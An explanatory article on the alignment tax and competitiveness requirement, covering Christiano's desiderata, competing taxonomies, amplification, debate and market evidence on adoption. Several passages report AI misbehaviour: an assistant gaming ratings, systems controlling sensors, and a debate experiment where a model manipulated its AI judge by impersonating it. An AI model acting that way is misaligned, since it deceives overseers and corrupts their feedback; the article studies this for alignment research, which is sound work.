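# Competitiveness as a requirement on alignment solutions

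## What the competitiveness requirement says

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. The competitiveness requirement holds that an alignment technique is worth developing only if the resulting systems are roughly as cheap, capable and timely as systems developers could build without concern for alignment. The position comes mainly from Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (AXRP, 2021).

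The word "try" is important in that definition. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) distinguished what a system is trying to do from how competent it is at doing it. An assistant that tries to book the flight its user asked for but misreads the timetable has failed at competence, and a better model will probably fix the fault. An assistant that has learned to book whichever flight earns it the best rating has a different aim, and more skill only makes it better at collecting ratings. Christiano expected competence to improve as AI advances and the problem of aims to persist, so he treated alignment as separate work with its own overhead.

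### The alignment tax

Developers can train a system fairly easily towards things they can measure, such as profit, or how often users press a button to say that the AI did well. What people actually want is more complicated and harder to check, so a developer who insists on it takes on extra work. The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early engineering argument for this in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a page on the explanatory website Arbital. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities instead of a single specialty.) He argued that aligning an advanced system means writing extra code, doing extra testing and giving up some of the fastest ways of doing things. He compared this to building rockets, which would be far cheaper if nobody minded them exploding. A careful team might build a second AI, trained on different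 data, to inspect the first. It could not use a huge, opaque neural network in a part of the system that people must be able to understand. If people have to approve every major step, the whole system can go no faster than they do.

The usual name for this burden is the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, defines it as whatever an aligned system requires or gives up compared with an unaligned one. This includes money, developers' time, additional computation and lost performance.

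At one extreme, there is no alignment tax: the aligned system does everything the unaligned one would do, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. According to LessWrong, reality probably falls somewhere in between. Christiano once illustrated the maximum tax by noting that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI system, because one can build a spreadsheet instead. The spreadsheet is safe, but it does none of the work people want advanced AI to do. Knowing that a safe option exists is therefore of little use without knowing how much a developer has to sacrifice to take it.

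Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and reports that he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. In the talk, Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Yudkowsky's page of February 2017 had already made the comparison without using the term. It describes two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success and the other taking every shortcut. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less.

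People still use the term loosely. Wiktionary defines the tax as a reduction in a system's capabilities, which leaves out the delay that Yudkowsky had in mind. It is also unclear which work counts toward the tax. Christiano posted the slides of the talk as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment there that the diagram applies the tax to alignment and not to competence. On that reading, the tax excludes the work of teaching the flight-booking assistant to read timetables, because a developer indifferent to alignment would have had to do it too.

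### The three desiderata and the unaligned benchmark

Christiano described the competitiveness requirement before he had a name for it. His January 2017 research plan, *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), compares a "benchmark AI", which is whatever system developers could build from the ingredients at hand, with an "aligned analog", a safe counterpart made from the same ingredients. The plan requires the analog to be aligned, to be nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and to remain both as the ingredients improve.

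A blog post of his from February 2017 turned this into three desiderata for alignment research in general.

- *Secure.* The technique should work in the least convenient world, as though nature itself were an adversary, and the support for it should include argument and analysis as well as trials in which nothing went wrong. Christiano did not ask that the AI perform well on every input, only that no input should lead it to try actively to hurt people.
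- *Competitive.* Ideally, aligned systems would be just as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. Alignment would then demand no extra engineering for each new field of use and not much more data or computation, and it would not forbid developers any particular method.
- *Scalable.* The technique should go on working as the underlying learning becomes more powerful. An approach that relies on an imperfect, hand-written measure of good behaviour will probably fail this test, since a sufficiently capable system will exploit the imperfections.

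Competitiveness and scalability depend on each other. If a technique breaks each time models improve, researchers must keep repairing it, and the ongoing work may eventually make the aligned system uncompetitive.

Calling a system "nearly as efficient" requires something definite to compare it with. In a March 2018 post, Christiano described one possible unaligned benchmark. The design trains three components in parallel. The first proposes actions and estimates how well they will turn out, using the look-ahead search of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The second predicts what the AI will observe after each action. The third is a reward function, fitted to people's scores for sequences of actions and predicted observations, that estimates how people would rate any new sequence. Together, the components search through long plans for the ones people would rate most highly.

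Christiano thought that, with very powerful networks, such a machine could plausibly outcompete humans decisively, and he expected it to be dangerous for two reasons. First, people rate what they can see, and it is often easier to control what reaches the sensors than to make the world good. Second, many different networks would score well in training, including some that had picked up the wrong goals and would pursue them skilfully in new situations. He then set out to find a variant that is nearly as good as this benchmark and does nothing terrible. The benchmark is useful because it specifies both the performance a safe system has to match and the behaviour it has to avoid.

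The requirement makes competitiveness relative to a starting point. For each research programme that might yield powerful AI, Christiano wanted a recipe that takes the programme's intermediate products (hardware, model designs, training algorithms) and makes from them an aligned AI able to compete with the programme's output. A commenter objected that even if programmes A and B each had such a recipe, someone might combine the products of both into an unaligned system that no aligned system could match. Christiano replied that he would get A working, then B, then the combination, using empirical guesses about which combinations people would deploy. He granted that some combinations would bring new problems. The unaligned benchmark therefore changes over time, and a technique that matches it one year may have to match a new one the next.

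### Reducing the tax and getting it paid

If there is an alignment tax, researchers can reduce it, or companies, governments and others can become willing and able to pay it. Either could keep the tax from being decisive, and Christiano's talk divided the work along these lines.

Researchers can reduce the alignment tax in two ways. They can speed up the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align, so that developers come to prefer them, or they can find ways to align the algorithms that developers already prefer. The recipe that Christiano wanted for each research programme is of the second kind. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry describes paying the tax as persuading individual actors to bear it and helping groups of them coordinate to bear it together. Shah, commenting on the slides, included one part of strategy and policy work here because it improves society's ability to pay technical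 taxes of this kind.

The competitiveness requirement calls for reducing the alignment tax. How far the tax must fall depends on how much of it companies can be expected, or forced, to bear. Someone who expects them to bear none will want the tax at or near zero, while someone who trusts governments to make every company bear it can accept a much larger one.

### Four versions of the requirement

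"Roughly as cheap, capable and timely" could mean several different standards, and writers on the subject often switch between them. The phrase also combines performance, cost and time, though a system can match the alternatives on one and not the others. Four versions of the standard are worth keeping separate.

*No extra cost.* The aligned system equals the best unaligned one in every respect. This is Christiano's ideal and LessWrong's "No Tax" case.

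With a *small fixed overhead*, the aligned system may need slightly more resources, by a percentage that stays the same at every size. Christiano's phrase "nearly as efficient" suggests something like this but gives no number. Ten per cent is a convenient example. Yudkowsky used the same figure, for time, to cast doubt on it, asking whether a project manager could deliver a deep, mission-critical feature in just 10% more time than a project that drops the feature and cuts all the corners.

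In the February 2017 post, Christiano gave a more precise criterion. He would count an alignment strategy as a success if its additional costs are sublinear, meaning that the fraction of resources spent on alignment research and on the overhead of running the system falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. If *R* is the cost of the unaligned system and *C*(*R*) is the extra cost of aligning it, then *C*(*R*)/*R* → 0 as *R* grows. In his exchange with the commenter, he had at first asked for a constant amount of extra work however large the project, but then withdrew that as too strong.

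*A bearable cost.* The tax is low enough that developers would be willing to pay it. LessWrong uses this wording for the goal of making existing algorithms more alignable. This version sets no figure because the limit depends on each developer's safety budget, which is how much usefulness, money or time the developer is willing or able to give up for safety.

A made-up example shows how far the numerical versions diverge. Suppose one technique costs a constant $50 million, another costs 10% of the system's cost, and a third starts at $50 million and grows with the square root of the system's cost.

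| Cost of unaligned system | Constant cost | 10% overhead | Square-root cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $50 million (50%) | $10 million (10%) | $50 million (50%) |
| $10 billion | $50 million (0.5%) | $1 billion (10%) | $500 million (5%) |
| $1 trillion | $50 million (0.005%) | $100 billion (10%) | $5 billion (0.5%) |

The square-root technique meets the sublinear criterion even though its cost rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom. The flat 10% never meets it, yet is cheaper for any system that costs less than $2.5 billion. So neither version implies the other. The sublinear criterion describes a trend, not the cost of the particular system a developer is about to build, so a technique could satisfy it and still be ruinously expensive in the years that matter. A falling share fails the criterion if it levels off, as with a tax that drops from 30% to 20% and stays there.

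The criterion is also harder to meet than it may look, because it includes the cost of running the system. Suppose a developer has a second model read every output of the main one, at a tenth of the main model's running cost. If the checker has to grow in step with the main model, its share stays at 10%. To meet the criterion, the checker would have to grow more slowly than the main model, so it would have to remain good enough even as it became weaker relative to the model it checks.

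### Three uses of the requirement

The claim that "alignment techniques must be competitive" can vary in purpose as well as strictness. People can use it to filter research ideas, to predict adoption, or to state a condition for a good outcome.

Researchers can use the requirement as a filter to decide where to spend their time. Christiano used it this way in February 2017, when he wrote that he was most interested in algorithms with all three properties and thought most research programmes very unlikely to deliver them. He knew the standard was demanding, and he preferred that people openly disagree with the strong form rather than quietly accept a milder one. Such a filter can be sensible even if developers would accept a somewhat less competitive system, just as an engineer may design a bridge for a heavier load than any lorry will carry.

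As a prediction, the competitiveness requirement means that developers under competition will not use techniques that cost too much. This is a claim about behaviour that evidence can bear on, but how specific it is depends on the version of the requirement. Under the 10% version, the prediction is that developers will drop a technique costing 15%, which may turn out to be wrong. Under the bearable-cost version, the prediction is nearly empty, because it amounts to saying that developers will not accept costs they are unwilling to accept.

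As a condition for a good outcome, the requirement means that things will go badly unless aligned systems can compete. Christiano did not hold this in its strict form. He told an audience in January 2017 that if an unaligned system has no efficient aligned counterpart, the result is a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close researchers came to one. On that view, a near miss still has value because it leaves lawmakers and negotiators less to do.

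The different uses of the competitiveness requirement can lead to different conclusions about the checking model. Its steady 10% overhead fails the sublinear criterion, so a researcher who filters strictly by that criterion would reject it. Developers might still adopt it, because if customers want checked outputs, nineteen developers out of twenty may find the overhead acceptable. Whether the outcome is good then depends on the twentieth. If that developer's unchecked system is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, wide adoption is not enough. Otherwise, a technique that the filter rejected has succeeded. If the overhead were 60%, perhaps no developer would adopt the checker unilaterally, as predicted, but a rule that bound all twenty could still bring it into use.

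## Performance, cost and timeliness as separate requirements

A checking model that adds 10% to running costs might delay a release by a week or by a year. It might leave the main model's answers alone, or it might block many that customers wanted. A developer would react to these cases quite differently, even though the added running cost is the same. Three researchers have split competitiveness into parts to keep such cases separate, though they divided it differently.

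### Three taxonomies

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, compared an AI system with its rivals in three respects. A system is *performance-competitive* to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, with speed included in performance. It is *cost-competitive* to the extent that it costs no more to build or operate. It is *date-competitive*, or timely, to the extent that developers can create it before its rivals or soon after. Kokotajlo searched an alignment forum for the word "competitive" and found that people usually meant performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both.

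Two months later, Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) divided competitiveness into two parts. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use a training procedure without losing the whole lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

Passing the training test depends on how far ahead a developer is, and passing the performance test depends on whether a system can fill economic niches, so neither test is simply a comparison with a rival system. A developer a year ahead could use a procedure that adds eight months and keep its lead, but a developer six months ahead would fall behind. A safe system could pass the performance test and still lose customers to an unaligned system that fills the same niches better.

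Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, wrote from inside a company that was selling language models, OpenAI. He counted costs instead of kinds of competitiveness. A *performance tax* is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and pay for the people who give feedback. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. (A pretrained model has learned to predict text, and nobody has yet trained it to be helpful.)

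| Burden of alignment | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished system does tasks worse | Performance | Performance | Performance tax |
| Research, data and training cost more | Cost | Training | Development tax |
| The system is ready later | Date | Training | Time-to-deployment tax, counted from the pretrained model |
| Each use costs more to run | Cost | No explicit place | Performance tax, if the extra computation makes up for lost quality |
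| Researchers must first discover the technique | Date, since missing ideas cause delay | No explicit place | Development tax on AGI, but not on today's models |

The three schemes match closely in the first two rows and less closely in the rows below. Leike measures the time-to-deployment tax from the end of pretraining, so a technique that changes pretraining, such as by leaving out some data, could delay a release without adding to this tax. That delay would count against the technique under Kokotajlo's date-competitiveness.

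Running costs are the hardest to classify. In the discussion under *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, Hubinger suggested that his training competitiveness was roughly Kokotajlo's cost and date combined. Kokotajlo agreed, but only because he expected the cost of operating AI systems to matter much less for control of the future than the cost of creating them. Another commenter thought running costs could be the more serious problem, since a developer can absorb a large one-time cost more easily than an ongoing one. His example was a system that still needs people to approve its actions long after its release.

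Developers' spending since then makes running costs hard to ignore. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and development and about half for inference, which means running finished models. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on computing power that year at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. A technique that doubled the cost of running every model would therefore have raised OpenAI's use of computing power by about half and Anthropic's spending on it by about 40%. A commercial developer would notice such an increase at once. These budgets do not refute Kokotajlo, because he was thinking of a contest for control of the future, which one early system might settle.

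The word "training" can also mislead when estimating costs. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A technique that lengthens the final run by 10% might therefore add little to the development budget, while one that needs hundreds of extra experiments could take up most of it.

### Three scenarios

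Kokotajlo built three scenarios to show that the kind of race determines which kind of competitiveness matters. He did not present them as the most likely futures.

In a *sudden takeoff*, also called FOOM, an AI system in one laboratory passes a threshold after which its abilities rise and its costs fall very quickly. Whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Timeliness then matters most. A project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if that system would be twice as capable at half the price.

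In a *gradual economic takeover*, which lasts for decades, the economy speeds up and fills with billions of AI agents, and no person, group or AI system holds most of the power. The values of the most popular agent designs shape the future. Popularity depends on price and quality, so a design that arrives a year late can still become one of the most popular.

The *final conflict* takes place in a similar economy, but several powerful factions spend almost a decade scheming against each other, mainly through propaganda and shifting alliances. Good strategy matters more than wealth in this conflict, so each faction needs the most capable AI advisers it can get and cares little what they cost, and the advisers' performance decides the outcome.

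Kokotajlo then assessed three approaches to alignment in these settings, calling his verdicts "mere hot takes". Value learning, which trains state-of-the-art systems to have human values, seemed to him strong on performance and good on cost but slow to get right, so it suits the gradual takeover, where there is time. Iterated amplification, which builds up a powerful system from imitations of human work, seemed more timely but weaker on cost and performance. That could be enough in a sudden takeoff, because the system only has to reach the threshold, and a project that close to success could attract the money to cover the extra cost. Impact regularisation, which makes a system avoid large effects on the world, might do well in the economy but fail badly in the final conflict, because an adviser to a world leader is useless if it avoids large effects.

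Amplification therefore looks better than value learning if the takeoff is sudden and worse if it is gradual. Calling a technique uncompetitive is incomplete without a description of the race it would compete in.

The sudden takeoff also exposed a weakness in the definition of timeliness. In later comments on his own post, Kokotajlo wondered whether the date should be when a system *can* be built or when someone builds it. If only a few projects could reach the threshold and all of them were responsible, the first one able to build a dangerous system might wait until a safer design was ready, making the race less intense than the technology alone would suggest.

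Kokotajlo also thought that a slower race could both help and hurt alignment. Developers willing to cut ethical corners gain an advantage, perhaps a small one, and a small advantage takes time to affect who wins. Over decades, many designs appear, and slight differences in cost and performance outweigh luck. A very fast race gives corner-cutting less time to make a difference, but it also leaves less time for alignment work. He suggested hoping for a speed in between.

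### Whether performance and cost are one number

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Christiano doubted that performance and cost needed separate names. He argued that a buyer can usually trade one for the other continuously, so it is simpler to call a system "competitive with X% overhead". If an aligned model is slightly worse, its owner can spend slightly more on it to get the same results. He thought this applied even to nuclear weapons, which look like a pure leap in performance, because one can ask how much more a conventional bombing campaign would cost for the same destruction.

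The method works best for small differences. Nobody can usefully picture an old technology with a thousand times the budget, partly because anyone spending that much would redesign it. Christiano therefore broke a large gap into small steps. If each technology in a series is 10% cheaper than the one before it, one can count the steps between the first and the last without imagining the first with a thousandfold budget.

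Kokotajlo replied that the value of performance relative to price varies enormously between scenarios. He suggested that doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in the gradual takeover, and to one per cent in the final conflict.

On Kokotajlo's figures, an alignment technique that halved a system's intelligence would impose an overhead of 300% in the economic scenario and 9,900% in the conflict. The scenarios also differ for smaller losses. His first figure fits a rule in which value rises with the square of intelligence, and his second fits a power of about 6.6. Under those rules, a system that is 10% less intelligent carries an overhead of 1/0.9² − 1, or 23%, in the economy and 1/0.9^6.6 − 1, or about 100%, in the conflict. Quoting a single X therefore requires assuming a scenario. Kokotajlo preferred to report the two quantities separately,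 as so much more computation for so much more capability.

Christiano's simplification seems reasonable for ordinary commercial products, since customers routinely compare quality and price, and the differences are often modest. It fails where the stakes are so high that people will pay almost anything for a small advantage. It also does not cover timeliness. Christiano said that whether amplification would be ready in time depended on how fast researchers worked it out, and money can only partly control that.

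Others in the discussion grouped the requirements differently. Hubinger combined cost with date. Another participant expected to talk mostly about performance and date together, because the performance of most approaches would depend on how much research went into them. Kokotajlo was content to say just "competitiveness" until a conversation needed more detail.

Hubinger used a two-way split because the two problems need different fixes. A proposal needs a stronger objective if the resulting system would not be useful enough, and a better training process if the system would be useful but cost too much to produce. He had at first used the term "objective competitiveness" for the usefulness of a system that succeeds at its objective. Kokotajlo pointed out that this is not quite the same as performance, since training might leave a system with a different aim, and it would then perform badly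 however good the intended objective was.

Performance and training cost can be treated as separate requirements, even though more training usually improves performance. One could object that any weak system is merely undertrained, but training runs tend to level off, as AlphaZero's playing strength did, and more of the same training then does not help. A developer also pays for training once, while a shortfall in performance recurs with every use.

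### Lost performance as extra computation

Leike proposed a way to measure the exchange that Christiano had in mind. If an unaligned model scores *Z* on some capability and the aligned model scores a lower *Z′*, the tax on that capability is the percentage of extra inference computation that the aligned model needs to reach *Z*. This measure can be converted into money, which is difficult to do with the drop in benchmark scores that researchers had mostly reported.

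His examples use best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model produces *n* answers to the same task and the developer keeps the best. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task, it does twice the work, and the tax is 100%. For a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, Leike multiplied four by 10% and got 40%. But one of the four answers is the one that the model would have produced anyway, and his first example leaves that answer out. Counting only the extra samples gives three times 10%, or 30%. If the share of tasks that need repeated sampling is *p*, the consistent formula is

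tax = *p*(*n* − 1).

Under the other method of counting, best-of-2 on every task would come out as 200%.

The formula also assumes that picking the best answer is free. A program can check many mathematics or coding answers for almost nothing, but for an essay the developer may need a second model to compare the answers. If that model costs a tenth as much per answer as the main one, using best-of-2 on every task adds 120% to the cost, with 100% for the second sample and 20% for judging both.

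Extra samples cannot make up for some losses. When OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses, Leike counted this as a performance tax. If a filter rejects every image of a certain kind, a customer who needs one won't get it however many times they try. Measured in computation, the tax on that use is infinite, though it is zero for a customer who never runs into the filter. The tax can also be negative, since some alignment training makes a model better at what customers want.

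The measure applies to one capability at a time, so a single figure for a whole model requires weighting the model's uses. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch models, though he expected that far more would be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research.

### Amplification and debate

Hubinger applied his two tests to eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. He also assessed outer alignment (whether people would want a system to pursue the objective) and inner alignment (whether training produces a system that pursues it). His competitiveness verdicts are qualitative, and nearly all are conditional. The conditions show where each proposal could lose to an unaligned rival.

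In *iterated amplification*, a person answers questions with the help of a model, and developers train the model to imitate the joint answers. The person then gives better answers with the help of the improved model, and the cycle repeats. With unlimited training, the model would match the output of a vast tree of people consulting one another, each working on a piece of the question. In Hubinger's version, a person and an earlier model also regularly inspect the new model for signs of deception.

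On training, he thought that imitating human language would probably be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for skills like fine motor control. The inspections add a separate risk. If training tends to produce models too opaque to pass them, the developer could be unable to proceed.

Amplification's performance depends on whether people can always break a hard problem into easier ones. If they can, amplification can solve whatever people want advanced AI to solve. It would fall short on any problem that requires a flash of insight that dividing up the work can't reproduce.

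One variation trains the model to win the approval of the person and the earlier model instead of imitating them. People are often better at recognising a good idea than at having one, so this variation could produce ideas no human would have thought of. It could also reward ideas that only sound good. Hubinger noted that if the flaws in bad ideas take a long time to appear, the system will at first seem more competitive than it is, and a developer comparing products at launch might choose the wrong one.

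In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Christiano, who had proposed amplification, said he was aiming for an overhead of about 10% on cost and performance together. He argued that most of the training need not involve the expensive part, the human-and-model pair that scores or supplies answers. If scoring one attempt costs ten times as much as making it, but only one attempt in a hundred needs a score, scoring adds about 10% to the cost. He called it a big open question whether this was possible, and said the best existing implementation was neither competitive nor able to stay aligned as models grew stronger.

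Later work on raising capability uses a similar loop without the human. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) describes training a model to give on its first attempt the kind of answer it would otherwise reach by revising. In the paper's idealised analysis, one version of the method makes the model's first attempt after *n* rounds of training equal to the original model's attempt number *n* + 1. The gains fade as further revision stops helping. The method moves computation from use to training, which amplification also needs to do if the final system is to be cheap to run. This is not evidence that the trained model stays aligned, because it learns from itself and not from a supervised pair.

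*Debate* is another way to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. Developers train a model to argue against a copy of itself in front of a human judge, hoping that truth is easier to defend than falsehood. In the version Hubinger assessed, the debaters can also cross-examine earlier copies of each other and inspect each other's internals for signs of deception.

Hubinger saw a good precedent for training models through debate, since self-play had produced strong systems for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. But unlike a game of Go, every debate needs a human to decide who won, so developers can collect far less data and the model has to learn much more from each example. They could train another model to predict the judge's decisions, though Hubinger warned that this might create new safety and competitiveness problems.

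Hubinger based his assessment of performance on a theorem that, with cross-examination, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a judge of limited computing power of the answer to any problem in NEXP. This class includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. The comparable result for the approval-based variation of amplification covers only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Hubinger thought debate might therefore be much more capable, but he added that no real model is arbitrarily strong and the difference might be very small in practice. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising stronger systems should focus on learning. A proof that ideal debaters could convince a judge does not show whether training will produce debaters anything like them.

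*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that tested both halves of Hubinger's assessment. The experiments trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. As "Alice", the model solved a problem, and as "Bob", it criticised the solution. A weaker AI model replaced the human judge and voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in the solution's favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The comparison runs trained the model without Bob.

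Without criticism, the model learned to manipulate the judge, often by inserting remarks that impersonated it. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With Bob present, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the comparison runs, and stayed close to that peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the comparison runs and direct training.

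That better performance made training slower and more difficult. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch went towards improving solutions, so the model took longer to reach its best accuracy. Using separate networks for the two roles would double the memory needed. The researchers also had to limit the length of Bob's criticisms, because in early trials Bob won almost every time by writing at length. A single overhead figure would not show that the debate-trained model was better than its counterpart but took more resources to produce.

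Debate can also add to running costs if developers use it to check answers after training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, the judges did better when a critic took part than when the answering model defended itself unopposed. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one criticism gave most of the benefit with less computation. Kenton and colleagues did find a rebuttal useful in training, but only after deliberately weakening the judge.

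An AI judge removes the data shortage that worried Hubinger, but it may be a worse judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people and several AI models on unfamiliar questions about science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing one expert argue for one side did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, just short of a statistically significant drop. Debate helped human judges more reliably than AI judges, but human judges cost more.

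Debate might take less of human judges' time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures oversight by the number of bits of a debate that a judge has to inspect in order to decide correctly, and its main theorem is that very few are enough. Each judgment would then take little of the judge's time, but the theorem does not establish how many judgments training will need, which was Hubinger's main concern.

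### Proposals that restrict the system

Amplification and debate aim to produce general systems, and much of the doubt about them is over how costly and difficult they would be to train. Other proposals in Hubinger's survey gain safety by limiting what the system does, which raises doubts about whether it would perform well enough.

*Microscope AI* does not involve building agents. Developers train a model only to predict data, use transparency tools to confirm that it is not pursuing goals of its own, and then study its internals to extract what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make decisions themselves. Hubinger expected training a good predictor to be competitive, given the success of language models such as GPT-2, but he could not say how expensive extracting the knowledge would be.

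He called performance perhaps the biggest question mark. Better-informed people might be enough for a small number of important decisions, such as those of a chief executive or a research director, and some customers might pay extra to deal with a human. For large numbers of small decisions, human labour would cost too much. The market has grown towards these small decisions. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's products served around one billion users, which is too many to have a person behind each answer.

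*STEM AI* works only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers train the system on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools to check that it never models anything else. Deceiving people should be much harder for a system with no knowledge of them.

Hubinger thought its training competitiveness would depend on how hard technical problems were for machine learning compared with language or robotics. The evidence on this is now encouraging. Elasky and colleagues observed that by May 2026 language models rivalled the best humans in domains where a program can check the answer, but lagged in less clear-cut ones such as creative writing and experimental design. Those models had learned from human writing, however, so their success shows that technical skill is trainable but not whether a model kept ignorant of people could match them.

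Whether STEM AI performs well enough to compete depends on what it is for. A system confined to technical problems can't do most of the work that people want from AI, but if it cured major diseases or developed new kinds of nanotechnology, it might be worth more than all of that work together. Its income could pay for aligning a more general successor. Hubinger's main reservation was that STEM AI could not do alignment research itself, because that requires thinking about people. It might also produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to align.

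## The argument that costly alignment will be abandoned

A developer that confines its system to technical problems gives up most of the market, and one that trains through debate accepts slower training. According to the main argument for the competitiveness requirement, competing developers will not keep making such sacrifices. The argument has five premises.

1. An aligned system made with the technique costs more than the unaligned benchmark.
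2. Developers compete for customers, capital or power.
3. Developers who skip the cost gain ground on those who pay it.
4. Those who pay then either drop the technique as well or lose influence.
5. No common rule (a limit or duty that binds every competitor at once) stops this.

Therefore the technique will not protect the world from unaligned AI, even if it works.

Christiano gave a version of this argument in his February 2017 post. He held that nobody can avoid trouble by adopting an uncompetitive technique on their own. If aligned systems are less efficient, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or from people who think unaligned AI is desirable. Governments could try to prevent this by requiring enough spending on alignment or restricting which systems developers deploy. Christiano expected enforcement to be difficult within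 one country and harder between countries, because a less prudent rival could overtake any country that held back its own AI industry.

He did not conclude that developers will abandon alignment whenever it has a cost, since he expected society to be able and willing to bear some cost. But a higher cost in premise 1 makes coordination harder, so the premises are connected. Developers gain a larger advantage by skipping alignment, and a rule has to be stronger to stop them.

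### Costs and competition

Premise 1 is false for techniques with a negative tax, and a developer has no commercial reason to drop those. But a tax that is low today may not stay low. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike expected that more capable models would at some point need different techniques. The argument would apply to any of those with a high tax.

Premise 2 describes the AI industry well enough, but Leike pointed out that costs would discourage even a monopolist from aligning its models. Customers value a less capable model less, high development costs put off investors, and each day of delay loses revenue from people who would have paid to use the unaligned model.

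Leike's point implies that removing rivals, by merger or agreement, would not remove the temptation to cut alignment. A monopolist would still be in a less precarious position than a competitor, though. Suppose alignment would reduce a company's yearly profit from $10 billion to $9 billion. A monopolist that pays for it keeps its customers and can afford to pay again the next year. A company with rivals may also lose some of its customers, which would leave it less able to pay the next time. Premise 4 depends on this loss of customers.

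### What customers do when one product is worse or dearer

Leike's argument for premise 3 starts with several companies that have equally capable pretrained models. If one company's alignment training weakens some capability, customers who care about that capability have a reason to switch to a competitor whose model is less aligned but does the job better.

Leike's example was again DALL·E 2. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions than OpenAI had imposed and were more widely adopted. Leike added that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. Differences in price, picture quality or ease of access could also explain the result. A better test would offer similar customers the same model with and without the restrictions. The example also concerns limits on what customers could make, rather than training a model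 to have the right aims. It is weak evidence for premise 3 and does not bear on premise 4, because it does not show that OpenAI gave up its restrictions in response to its rivals' wider adoption.

Price differences between language models provide more evidence, although they mostly have nothing to do with alignment. Much of the data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one name in their code. If a 10% disadvantage is prohibitive anywhere, as Leike thought it might be, it should be prohibitive there.

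A slightly higher price does not seem to lose a developer most of its usage. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated that a typical model on OpenRouter loses about 0.7% of its share of usage when its price is 1% higher. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared companies that host the same model and found a loss of slightly more than 1%. By these estimates, a 10% higher price would lose a developer between 6% and 10% of its usage. *State of AI* (2026) found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more usage, but it compared different models, and better models tend to cost more. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for measured capability, but their estimate may also be somewhat low if expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss.

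Customers respond far more strongly to capability than to price. Zhang and colleagues put models on a common scale built from many benchmarks and found that an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share by about fifteen. The models in use improved by roughly one standard deviation a year. A technique that set a model back by a tenth of a standard deviation, or about five weeks of progress, would therefore reduce its share by about a quarter. A 10% higher price would reduce its share only as much as falling about nine days behind.

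Delay loses a company revenue for the same reason. A leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of what it lost. In programming, the share halved in nine weeks, while in translation it did not fall during the first year. A small loss of capability would therefore matter much less to a company selling translation.

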